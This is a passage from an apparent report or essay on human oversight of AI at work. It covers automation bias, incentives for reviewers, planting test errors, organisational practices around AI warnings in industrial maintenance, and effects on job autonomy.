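Losing any one of these can make the check worthless. An official who has plenty of time but sees only the AI's summary is likely to approve a wrong draft, and so is a colleague who has the whole file but only twenty seconds to read it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and of interface design second. The table supports this view, since a better screen could supply some of the information but very little of the rest.

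### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt with industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator took over when something abnormal happened. Hollnagel and Dekker's *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024) describes an irony in her sense as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

Engineers automated these plants partly because operators make mistakes, then relied on operators to catch the automation's mistakes. But even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An operator who seldom runs the plant also gets out of practice, yet she has to take over just when the situation is unusual. And if the computer processes more factors than she can, and faster, she cannot check its decision, only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable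 systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

This last difficulty is greater for the official who checks drafts. A gauge in a plant may show an odd reading, but a language model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong, as the consulting experiment showed.

### Following, and failing to notice

In a summary of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. An official makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, for instance by rejecting an applicant because the AI's draft does. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem that the AI did not flag. Omissions are probably harder to prevent, since nothing on the screen prompts her to look for the problem.

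People relied too much on automated advice long before language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites 1999 research on flying by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when they had automation. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

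*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. An office that requires one click to approve an AI's recommendation but a page of reasons to reject it therefore biases its officials towards approval.

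*Trusting the Tool* reports that an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Linking every claim in a draft to a page in the applicant's file might make checking easy enough, but a well-written paragraph of reasons would not.

Knowing about the risk doesn't remove it either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI described as usually but not always correct, and finds that giving them useful help is difficult. EU law sensibly requires people overseeing high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias, but this doesn't address most of what the table above lists.

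### Do people look less when the AI is better?

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI, and others received recommendations that were right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or practically always. He told them how accurate their AI was and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accurate screening. The figures below exclude the near-perfect AI. They are approximate because they come from regression estimates.

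| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

The difference in time is large and statistically significant, but the difference in correct decisions between the two AIs is not significant (p ≈ 0.5). On another measure, which accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, those with the weaker AI did better, though the result was only borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better results by giving people a less accurate AI.

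In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) objects that the firm would have done much better without the recruiters. The stronger AI alone would have been right 85 per cent of the time, about ten points more than the people using it. He also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They described the stronger AI as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" with "some", which may have caused part of the effect.

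The table supports the first objection. Recruiters with the stronger AI spent less time on each application, but they still overrode about 26 per cent of its recommendations, when only 15 per cent were wrong. So the experiment is decent evidence that people spend less time reviewing when they believe the AI is good, but it does little to support buying a worse one.

People checking facts with a language model also put in less effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid 1,501 US adults to each judge whether 30 statements were true, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the estimate showed certainty than when it was 50 per cent. Much of this is reasonable, because the researchers had adjusted the estimates so that those showing certainty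 were usually right, but it also means less checking of the few that were wrong.

### Looking is not enough

A reviewer can try hard and still make poor use of the AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. They saw the X-ray either alone or with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers used the combined judgement of five chest specialists as the right answer.

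The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimate moved their assessments towards it by 18 per cent of the usual gap, but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought the radiologists' assessments about 4 per cent closer to the specialists' verdict, so they had useful information to add.

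Agarwal and colleagues trace the disappointing average to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two assessments as independent, although both were based largely on the same X-ray. The same shadow on the image can lead both the radiologist and the AI to the wrong conclusion, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

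Laziness is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists took slightly longer with the AI than without it, and a randomly offered chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy had no significant effect on the results. The fact-checkers had a similar weakness. Twenty-nine per cent of the statements they rated as definitely false were true, and overconfidence in their own information accounted for almost all of their failure to follow the model when they should have.

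The usual advice to be more critical of AI would help an official who approves everything, but it would probably make these radiologists and fact-checkers less accurate. An organisation needs to find out which way its own reviewers err, by counting both the wrong outputs they let through and the correct ones they overturn.

### Why checking gets more expensive as AI improves

Even a capable reviewer needs an incentive to check the AI's work, and that incentive weakens as mistakes become rarer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon formalised this in 2025 as the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises their result.

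Suppose the AI errs with probability *p*, and a reviewer who spends effort *e* catches an error with probability *q(e)*. The share of cases that are still wrong after her review is:

*Final error = p × (1 − q(e))*

Her effort costs her *c(e)* in time and concentration. The employer cannot see how hard she looks, so it pays a bonus *b* for each case that turns out to be correct. On average, a case is worth this much to her:

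*b × [1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e)*

She will look harder as long as a little more effort brings in more than it costs, and stop where the two are equal:

*b × p × q′(e) = c′(e)*

Here *q′(e)* is the extra chance of catching an error from a little more effort, and *c′(e)* is the cost of that effort. To keep her effort constant, the employer must keep *b × p* constant. If *p* falls from 10 to 1 per cent, the bonus must rise tenfold.

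Yin and colleagues use the simple forms *q(e) = e* and *c(e) = e² ÷ 2*. For example, if costs are in euros and the employer wants reviewers to catch 80 per cent of errors, the effort costs a reviewer 32 cents per case.

| AI error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases before review | After review | Bonus needed per correct case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | €8 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 | €80 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.2 | €800 |

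Nearly all of this money goes to cases that would have been right anyway. When the AI errs 1 per cent of the time, fining her €80 for every error she misses would motivate her just as well and cost her only 16 cents a case on average. But the model rules out negative pay, and few employers could fine an official €80, let alone €800, for missing an error.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule that depends only on whether outputs are correct, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, although it may grow more slowly than in the table. Such rules include paying by results on a random sample of ordinary cases, a method many offices use to control quality.

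Real officials also care about applicants and about doing their job properly, so the figures do not forecast wages. But *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, warns that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive when the AI hardly ever fails. It says a rational firm may instead delay the better AI, prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or drop the review and accept occasional failures.

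Checking may also decline suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. In this model, a very small change in her skill at checking, or in the quality of the AI, can change which option she chooses. A manager who saw careful reviews last month could therefore find none after the AI is updated.

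In another model, Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show that a more capable AI improves joint results if workers judge its ability correctly. If they overrate it, they reduce their effort too much, and a better AI can make the results worse. An organisation can at least measure how often the AI is wrong on its own cases and tell the reviewers. Neither model has been properly tested in a workplace.

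The formula for final error is also too kind to reviewers, because it assumes that they never spoil a correct output. The recruiters did so often. If a reviewer overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs, the review reduces errors only when:

*p × q(e) > (1 − p) × f*

Suppose an AI errs in 1 per cent of its decisions and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those errors. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if *f*, the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns, stays below 0.81 per cent. If *f* is 1 per cent, she adds more errors than she removes.

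### Planting errors

Since the trouble is that real errors are too rare to reward, Yin and colleagues propose adding artificial ones. For a small, random share of cases, the employer replaces the AI's output with a wrong answer and pays a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. Reviewers know how often this happens but not in which cases. If *r* is the share of planted errors, she now stops where:

*r × b × q′(e) = c′(e)*

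The payment needed no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. In the example above, an employer that plants errors in 5 per cent of cases and pays €16 for each one caught gets the same effort as before. The payments average 64 cents a case, whether the AI errs 10 per cent of the time or 0.1 per cent, and preparing the errors costs extra.

The planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes and skip checking the rest. The employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do on a large scale, or reuse AI mistakes that somebody has already corrected. Reused mistakes are more realistic, but an office with a good AI may not have many.

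Yin and colleagues tested the method on real survey and protein data with simulated workers, who behaved as the model assumes. It needed 70 to 80 per cent less money than existing methods for equally precise estimates. This is little evidence of how tired or resentful people would respond. There is some practical precedent in airport security, where screening machines insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep staff alert and measure how many they catch. Planted errors may also help people who need no bonus, by making errors less rare. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

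A benefits office would have to make sure that no planted error reached an applicant. It should also include correct drafts in the test and count how many of them officials overturn, because a bonus based only on errors found encourages people to report errors that aren't there. It should use the results mainly to judge how the work is organised. If most officials miss a planted error, the quota or the screen is more likely to be the cause than the officials themselves. Using hidden tests to rank staff would conflict with the aim of giving them more autonomy.

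### Judging the case first

Another remedy is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research that found this reduces over-reliance. She has to read the file herself, and if she and the AI disagree, the case deserves a second look.

Officials and the AI are each right on 80 per cent of the benefits office's mixed applications. Suppose that they err independently and that the only choices are to grant or refuse. They will agree on the right answer in 64 per cent of cases, agree on the wrong one in 4 per cent, and disagree in the remaining 32 per cent. If a second official, working independently, settles the disagreements, the office gets 89.6 per cent of cases right, compared with 86.4 per cent when an official only receives advice.

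This gain requires an average of 1.32 human judgements per case, so the AI saves no labour. An office could reserve the method for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong, or use it on a random sample to check how well officials decide on their own. The calculation also holds only if errors are independent. The radiologists' errors were not independent of the AI's, so where a person and an AI read the same file, they may agree on a wrong answer in more than 4 per cent of cases.

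Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also doesn't help a person combine the two opinions well. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence across the experiment that the order of the readings affected accuracy. Committing to an answer first could even make people who already trust themselves too much less willing to give way. The example therefore sends disagreements to a second official instead of asking the first to reconsider.

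### Fewer cases, chosen well

If people's attention is scarce, an organisation can direct it to the cases where the AI is unsure. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this in a second round of their fact-checking experiment. The AI decided alone when it was fairly certain, and people decided the other cases.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
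| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when fairly certain, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when fairly certain, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Sorting the cases beat having people review all of them by 2.6 percentage points and took much less human work. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases made little difference. This agrees with the image experiment in the previous section, where most of the gain came from giving each case to the right decision-maker.

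But the advantage over full automation was small, and it is shrinking. GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of 2026, the best arrangement would still send people a substantial share of the statements but be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The participants were ordinary adults checking statements from Wikipedia. Officials who have spoken to the applicant know things the AI does not, so they should stay useful for longer.

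When cases are sorted by the AI's certainty, nobody looks at those in which it is certain and wrong. An office that sorts cases this way should still send officials a random sample of the automated decisions. It should also check regularly that decisions the AI rates as 95 per cent certain are right about 95 per cent of the time.

There is less direct evidence on how the amount of review work affects checking. Huang and colleagues cite earlier findings that checking weakens under time pressure and mental load, especially on complex cases, where failures are most likely. The effect may be slight within a single hour, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked faster in the second half of the task without becoming less accurate. None of these experiments lasted for months, the period that matters to an employer.

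An official with 100 hours a month has six minutes for each of 1,000 applications, or fifteen minutes if sorting leaves her with 400. She gains those nine minutes only if her manager does not give her more cases to fill the time. Managers are tempted to do so because careful checking reduces output. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses that rose where human judgement was likely to add most improved the joint results of people and AI, but they also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks. An office that rewards careful checking therefore cannot also expect staff to meet the old quota.

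### A reviewer to take the blame

Some critics argue that a reviewer who cannot really check an AI's output is worse than no reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people mostly cannot do what such policies ask of them, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and allow agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility.

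A nominal reviewer who catches a few errors is better than no reviewer only if adding her changes nothing else. Suppose an office would accept an error rate of at most 3 per cent from an AI that decided alone, but accepts 5 per cent because an official signs every decision. If she catches a fifth of the errors and makes no correct decision wrong, 4 per cent of decisions are still wrong, and applicants are worse off than they would have been without her. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that requiring a human in the loop without changing pay and accountability can create an illusion of control.

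Blaming the official is a separate harm, and it is unfair to her even if her presence reduces errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition that would prevent it: responsibility must lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The manager who set the quota may well meet this condition, but an official with twenty seconds per case and no say over the quota does not.

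The critics' argument holds only for reviewers who lack the conditions in the table at the start. An office can find out which kind of reviewers it has by planting errors in the AI's drafts and counting how many its officials catch, and how many correct drafts they overturn. If the results are poor and the office is unwilling to pay for more time, better information or smaller caseloads, it should stop presenting the official's signature as a safeguard. Where the law allows the AI to decide alone, the office can then tell applicants that the AI makes the decision and name the manager responsible for its mistakes.

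## What must the organisation around the AI provide?

The official in the benefits office can catch a wrong draft only if she has information, competence, time, authority and a reason to check. She can arrange very little of this herself. Her manager sets the quota, the IT department decides what appears on her screen, and how her colleagues react the first time she rejects a draft will affect whether she does it again. Herrmann and his colleague Sabine Pfeiffer therefore argue that people can stay in the loop only if the organisation does too. Herrmann argues in *Keeping the organization in the loop* (2025) that human oversight requires both technical measures and organisational practices.

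An organisation must provide more than permission to override the AI, because a rule has no effect until staff act on it. Herrmann distinguishes the regulations that managers issue from conventions, the patterns of behaviour that a group comes to expect of its members. An agency can announce that officials may reject any draft, but if the first official who does so has to defend herself at the next team meeting, her colleagues will learn not to reject drafts. Managers must also return to the matter after they introduce the AI, because laws, contracts and suppliers change, and retraining changes the AI itself.

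### From a warning to a repair

The idea came out of research on predictive maintenance, which uses data on a machine's condition to repair it before it breaks down. The interviews at the car plant brought up 77 separate challenges in fitting the warning system into the work, which involved more than reading a warning and inspecting the machine.

In the planned workflow, an operator who is still unsure after the inspection takes the warning to a meeting of specialists. They decide whether it matters, who should do the repair, and when. They may leave a suspect part in place until the weekend, when other repairs are due, and meanwhile buy a replacement and store it near the machine. The next shift needs to know about this, or it will find an open warning on a running machine and start again. If the warning was wrong, or a machine breaks down without one, operators and specialists also have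 to consider changing the thresholds.

### Two kinds of alarm

Herrmann's second case is the customer service division of a pump manufacturer, which was already using its AI. The company installs pumps at its customers' sites, where sensors record how the pumps run. Customers can use the monitoring software themselves, but many leave the monitoring to the service team. The team studies the first data to get to know a customer's equipment, then meets the customer's operators to explain the software.

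The software raises two kinds of alarm. A rule-based alarm goes off when a reading crosses a threshold that staff have set from experience with earlier malfunctions. Anomaly detection uses machine learning to flag data that deviate from the pump's normal operation. It doesn't need a description of a fault in advance, so it can pick up problems that nobody has seen before, but it also flags rare, harmless events. A case can also begin with a customer's complaint or a trend that somebody notices in a graph.

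The service team includes data analysts and technical specialists, such as electricians and mechatronic engineers. An analyst can work out which combination of readings triggered an alert, and a specialist can judge whether that combination points to a fault. They need each other to decide what to do, and they often consult the customer too. The team also meets the software's developers every week, with the analysts acting as go-betweens.

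### What managers have to arrange

Herrmann describes eight organisational practices that must accompany the use of AI. The central one is coordination by management, which includes rules on who may change an AI result and under what conditions. To write such rules, managers need to distinguish intervention from reconfiguration, as Herrmann (2026) does in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. An intervention affects a single case or a limited period, while a reconfiguration changes the system for everybody from then on. His example is an office coffee machine. Somebody who turns a knob to get more water in one cup is intervening, and the next person still gets the usual coffee. If the knob changed every later cup, turning it would be a reconfiguration, and colleagues would want a say.

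An operator who has a spare pump ready can intervene by ignoring a warning about the current one to see how long it will keep running. She can also raise the warning threshold for this one case. Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by how much planning they take, from rejecting a result to making changes with side effects on several connected processes. He derived the levels from a psychological theory of action, not from observing people at work.

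Operators also need time at work to examine why the AI issued a warning. In the pump company, an analyst and a technician had to talk to each other to find the explanation, which designers usually expect the software to supply. If a manager counts only how many warnings each operator closes, operators have a reason to skip such conversations.

Rejecting a warning is riskier for the operator than accepting it. If she ignores it and the machine fails, the record will show that she was warned, whereas if she follows a false warning, the company loses some time and perhaps a spare part, and probably nobody asks why. Herrmann wants team leaders to prepare and encourage staff to reject or adjust AI results, and says employees need to know that colleagues and supervisors will appreciate it. Appreciation is rather weak protection, and it would be safer to have a written rule that an operator who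 kept within agreed limits and noted her reasons will not take sole blame for a breakdown.

Her decision also affects people who never saw the warning, such as the repair crew or a customer waiting for parts. Management has to identify them and make sure they hear about the decision.

Somebody must also supervise the AI and the overrides. This includes testing the AI after each reconfiguration, checking whether staff had good reasons to change its results, and looking for overrides that keep recurring. Herrmann gives the example of brake assistants in lorries, which sometimes brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the assistant off and forget to switch it on again. A button that suspends it for a set time would be safer, but if drivers press the button at every junction, the system needs reconfiguring.

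The company can only discover this if it records the overrides. Ten operators who each dismiss the same false warning twice a week make about a thousand corrections a year, but the AI won't improve if nobody collects them. Reviewers sometimes overturn correct results, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did, so a specialist should approve the corrections before anyone uses them to retrain the AI.

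### Ten patterns

These practices do not determine how much of the work goes to whom. Herrmann describes ten patterns, most drawn from options that people in the two companies discussed. The last three come mainly from the literature.

| Pattern | What it leaves to people | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI as part of a workflow | Either approving the AI's steps or driving the process | Approval can become routine |
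| Central control | Adjusting the AI, for a few key users | Key users are far from the machines |
| Bottom-up improvement | Adjusting the AI, for the staff who work with the machines | Informal decisions are hard to trace |
| AI findings turned into rules | Finding out why the AI flagged something and writing a rule | Extra work |
| Explanation as teamwork | Combining expertise to explain a result to colleagues and customers | Takes working time |
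| Learning across the organisation | Using what the AI reveals to improve other departments' work | Formal reporting can get in the way |
| AI results discussed in meetings | Weighing warnings together and agreeing on a response | Many people to coordinate |
| AI as a teammate | The final decision, after a discussion that includes the AI | People may lose control |
| AI as a tool | The user's own judgement of the case | Little help if the AI is hard to understand |
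| AI as a sparring partner | Solving the problem first, then comparing solutions | Staff must be able to compete with the AI |

### Who drives the workflow?

The first pattern includes the two versions described earlier for the car plant. In one, the AI starts a repair and a supervisor approves each step. In the other, the operator leads the work and consults the AI. Interviewees who had the first version in mind assumed that nearly every warning was real. The pump company's analysts did not assume this about their anomalies, so people check at more points in their workflow.

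The two workflows also differ when the AI misses a fault. The AI-driven workflow starts with a warning, so nothing happens if the sensors miss a fault. In the human-driven workflow, an operator who hears an odd noise can open a case. Either she or the AI may then propose a solution, and someone checks whether it is sound before the repair begins. Each time the AI's proposal is inadequate, staff decide whether to adapt the system. The supervisor in the AI-driven workflow has no such role in improving the system. Herrmann suggests enriching his job with tasks such as finding a repair worker for a weekend shift, but this would not give him the operator's knowledge of the machine.

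The practical value of the human-driven version depends largely on the share of false warnings. Suppose a plant receives 100 warnings a month and each inspection takes half an hour. Those 50 hours of inspections can prevent 40 unnecessary repairs if 40 warnings are false, but only two if two are false. When false warnings are that rare, the case for the human-driven version has to rest on the faults that the AI misses and on the quality of the operator's job. A plant could also use both versions, with automatic scheduling for the types of warning that have nearly always proved right.

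### Key users or the people at the machines?

Managers in the car plant considered the key-user scheme partly because they feared operators would tamper with the settings. Key users would also decide who does the resulting maintenance and when, and managers could monitor every change centrally. Interviewees worried that key users, far from the machines, would act more on mistrust than on expertise.

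In the bottom-up alternative, the people who run, set up and repair the machines may change the AI directly, but at first only as an experiment. A team of experienced operators, foremen and specialised workshops then decides whether to make the change permanent. The team discusses its advantages and disadvantages, reviews past cases when useful, and may set a trial period.

Reviewing past cases is a good safeguard against the abuse that managers feared. A higher threshold can only remove or delay warnings, so the team can go through last year's warnings and see which ones would have disappeared. Suppose 30 of 50 would have disappeared. If all 30 were false, the operators have a strong case for the change. If four of them pointed to real faults, the team has to weigh losing those four warnings against avoiding 26 wasted inspections. Lowering a threshold is harder to test this way because it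 would produce warnings that nobody has investigated.

Bottom-up improvement still risks informal decisions that nobody can reconstruct later, which managers may experience as a loss of control. A compromise could be to treat intervention and reconfiguration differently: operators could intervene in single cases as they see fit, provided they record it, while permanent changes would need the team's agreement. A key user could then enter these changes and keep the records without having to judge machines she does not know. Whether operators have a formal right to a say in these decisions is a matter for their representatives and the law.

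### Turning AI findings into rules

When the pump team understands why the anomaly detection flagged a customer's pump, the team protects the pump against a malfunction and adds a rule to the rule-based software. The next time the same readings occur, the technician gets an alarm and can look up the rule that triggered it.

This helps staff stay in control of a system whose reasoning they cannot read directly, although Herrmann points out that it could look like unproductive extra work, since the AI had already found the deviation without the rule. A rule also stays the same when somebody retrains the AI, and new colleagues can learn it. Technicians come to understand data analysis better, and analysts learn how pumps work.

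The new rules could help the departments that design and build the pumps, for example to make them more durable. At the pump company, though, a formal reporting system governed what the service team passed on to other departments. Herrmann would like departments to share such knowledge more freely.

The method suits findings that depend on only a few sensor readings. But a language model's assessment of a benefits application may depend on the whole file, and nobody can turn that into a threshold. The office would have to settle for less, such as a list of the kinds of case in which the model has often been wrong.

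### Teammate, tool or sparring partner?

If the car plant treated the AI as a teammate, the AI would take part in the meeting about a warning, justify the warning and propose solutions. Operators would no longer have to report its output to their colleagues. The team would keep reviewing how well the AI performs and which tasks it may take on, such as setting the repair date or assigning the crew. Handing over each task would save managers some work and reduce people's control a little. Herrmann insists that the AI can join the discussion but that people must make the final decision and answer for it. People may find it hard to keep that role if the AI argues fluently and the meeting is short.

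Using the AI as a tool avoids that problem but does not suit a system as unreliable as the car plant's. Herrmann therefore recommends combining this approach with the patterns for explanation and discussion.

A sparring partner has a different purpose, which is to make people better at the work. Herrmann (2026), in *AI as a Sparring Partner*, defines it as an AI that both cooperates with its users and challenges them, at a level that neither overtaxes nor underchallenges them. Sparring is explicit if somebody has designed or prompted the AI for the role, for example to play a customer who is hard to satisfy. It is implicit if the user takes an ordinary AI solution and tries to improve on it. In the car plant, the operator would work out her own response to a warning and only then ask the AI for one. (Judging first may also reduce over-reliance, as the previous section explained.)

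A literature search on the idea found 650 papers, of which only 16 considered it in depth, and learning at work was largely missing from them. Herrmann's suggested procedures are untested. The role also assumes that staff can match the AI or learn to, which is becoming less likely for many tasks. Herrmann does allow for a stronger AI that adapts to the trainee's level. One of his benchmarks for finishing the training is that the user can predict the AI's output, which would help a reviewer even if she never outperforms the AI.

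### From low to very high effort

Herrmann sorts the effort that an organisation can put into all this along eight dimensions, with four levels each.

| Dimension | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work processes | AI supports separate tasks | AI supports shared tasks or takes over a whole job | AI is part of organisation-wide processes | Partner organisations redesign their joint processes around AI |
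| Other technology | AI stands alone | AI extends other tools | AI connects to workflow software | Staff regularly improve the technology with what they learn from AI |
| Teams | No AI teammates | In a few teams | Across the company | AI also coordinates teamwork |
| Quality checks | Only at the start | Regular, by individual users | Shared by teams | Continuous, in all relevant processes |
| Explanations | Hardly used after the start | For individuals, in exceptional cases | Worked out in teams with specialists | Used across the organisation and with partners |
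| Improving the AI | Left to the supplier | Users report needs to specialists | Professionals and small teams adjust it | A task for the whole company |
| Discussing AI use | Not planned | Occasional, in a few teams | Company-wide but occasional, or systematic for some tasks | Systematic, company-wide and with partners |
| Learning | Only at the start | For some individuals | Part of teams' daily problem-solving | Company-wide and with partners |

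A company at the low level in every row might give one planner an AI tool, train her once and wait for the supplier's updates. The pump service team is closer to the high level in several rows, because technicians and analysts explain anomalies together and develop the rules further. Herrmann expects the effort to rise when the AI is unfinished, the problems are unusual, or staff adjust results instead of just accepting or rejecting them.

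Herrmann hypothesises that more effort brings an organisation closer to the goals of human-centred AI. This is doubtful for the table as a whole. The first three rows describe how far AI reaches into the organisation, and Herrmann notes that oversight and autonomy are easier at a low level of integration. The other five rows describe what the organisation does so that people can understand, question and improve the AI. A company could score "very high" on the first three and "low" on the rest. Its AI would order parts and assign staff across several firms, while nobody had examined an explanation since the launch. People there would probably have less influence than in a company that scored "low" on every row. A better guide is to increase effort in the last five rows as the level in the first three rises.

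### How strong is the evidence?

The two cases are good evidence that the problems exist, but both come from industrial maintenance. The people interviewed at the car plant were still introducing the system, so they were partly describing what they expected. Nobody compared plants with and without the practices, or measured whether the practices led to fewer breakdowns, fewer false alarms or better jobs. The eight dimensions, like the patterns, have not been tested.

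Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Keeping the Organization in the Loop as a General Concept*, compared the framework with literature on AI in radiology to check whether it also fits a very different field. They found a series of overlaps, but also gaps, and extended the framework to cover whole workflows, supervision and quality assurance. The overlaps make it more plausible that hospitals face similar organisational tasks. The comparison is a weak test, though, because they could extend the framework to include whatever the literature added. It also does not show that hospitals with these practices do better.

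### An experiment with a prescribed procedure

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. that tested whether it helps to prescribe how employees work with AI. The 388 participating employees worked in pairs, all with access to Microsoft Copilot. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in its part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript.

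| | Free choice of method | Prescribed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a document | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score (maximum 22) | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length in words | 740 | 454 |

The difference in quality is large, but several things could have inflated it. All the pairs with a free choice worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon. A language model graded the documents and favoured long ones, and allowing for length reduces the gap from 5.0 to 3.3 points. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and they work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot. However, the gap is much larger than the usual effects of time of day on mental performance, and it remains under worst-case assumptions about the pairs that produced nothing.

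Of 62 pairs that produced a document and reported how they had worked, only 22 had followed the procedure and used Copilot together, and 23 had been unable to meet. Even those 22 scored well below the pairs with a free choice, with 12.5 points against 17.2 after adjustment. The procedure took time, and Copilot had to write from a transcript without the employees' knowledge of the organisation.

The experiment is evidence against the assumption that more organisation around AI is always better. The prescribed procedure required people to talk to each other, which Herrmann recommends, but it took away their choice of how to use the AI. It also remained a regulation in his sense, because the pairs had no chance to adapt it or develop their own convention. The experiment does not refute the idea of keeping the organisation in the loop, since it lasted one day and nobody had to assess a warning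 or defend an override.

In a second task, employees worked alone on a response to concerns about AI. Those from the prescribed-procedure group first received training that presented AI as a "thought partner", while the others learned to operate Copilot as software. This comes close to a test of the teammate and tool views, but the result is inconclusive. Scores averaged 18.1 out of 20 after the partner training and 17.3 after the software training, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). More people reached the top score after the partner training (77.0 per cent compared with 61.8 per cent). But the researchers chose that comparison only after seeing that most documents had full marks, and fewer than half the people in the partner group handed anything in.

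Farach and colleagues advise organisations to pilot such procedures before introducing them widely. The car plant could try the meetings about warnings with one or two teams for a few months. The division would record the number of meetings, how long warnings stay open and the number of unnecessary repairs. It would let the teams change the routine before anyone else has to follow it.

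## What does AI do to people's autonomy at work?

Half the pairs at Gap had to follow a procedure that took away their choice of how to use Copilot. Such choices are part of job autonomy, a worker's freedom to decide on methods, timing and judgements. In Hackman and Oldham's model, autonomy has a single score, but AI can increase one part of it while reducing another.

### Methods, timing and decisions

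Parker and Grote distinguish three kinds of control over the work itself. Method autonomy is the freedom to choose how to do a task, and timing autonomy the freedom to choose when. Decision autonomy is influence over what happens, both in single cases and in general. (They treat the choice of working hours and workplace, such as working from home, as a separate matter.)

An official in the benefits office has method autonomy if she can decide whether to phone an applicant or read the documents first. She has timing autonomy if she can leave a difficult case until tomorrow, and decision autonomy if her own judgement settles whether the applicant gets the money. AI could affect each of these in either direction:

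| Kind of autonomy | AI widens it if | AI narrows it if |
|---|---|---|
| Method | She chooses which parts of a case to give to the AI | Every case has to start from the AI's draft |
| Timing | Drafts wait until she is ready for them | The software opens the next case as soon as she closes the last |
| Decision | The AI gives her knowledge that only specialists had, and she may act on it | She may reject a draft, but her manager then decides the case |

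In all six situations, she could give the final approval. But an official who approves drafts in a fixed order and at a fixed speed has very little other control over her work.

### Why the same technology can do either

Digital technology spreads information, so employees can make decisions that they once had to refer to a superior. But the same information allows a central system to decide for everyone. Parker and Grote give the example of banks, where statistical models replaced local lending officers' judgements of creditworthiness. Supporters argue that central decisions are more objective and make the whole system work better. Amar Bhidé counters that such models can be inaccurate when conditions change quickly, and that their use contributed to the financial crisis.

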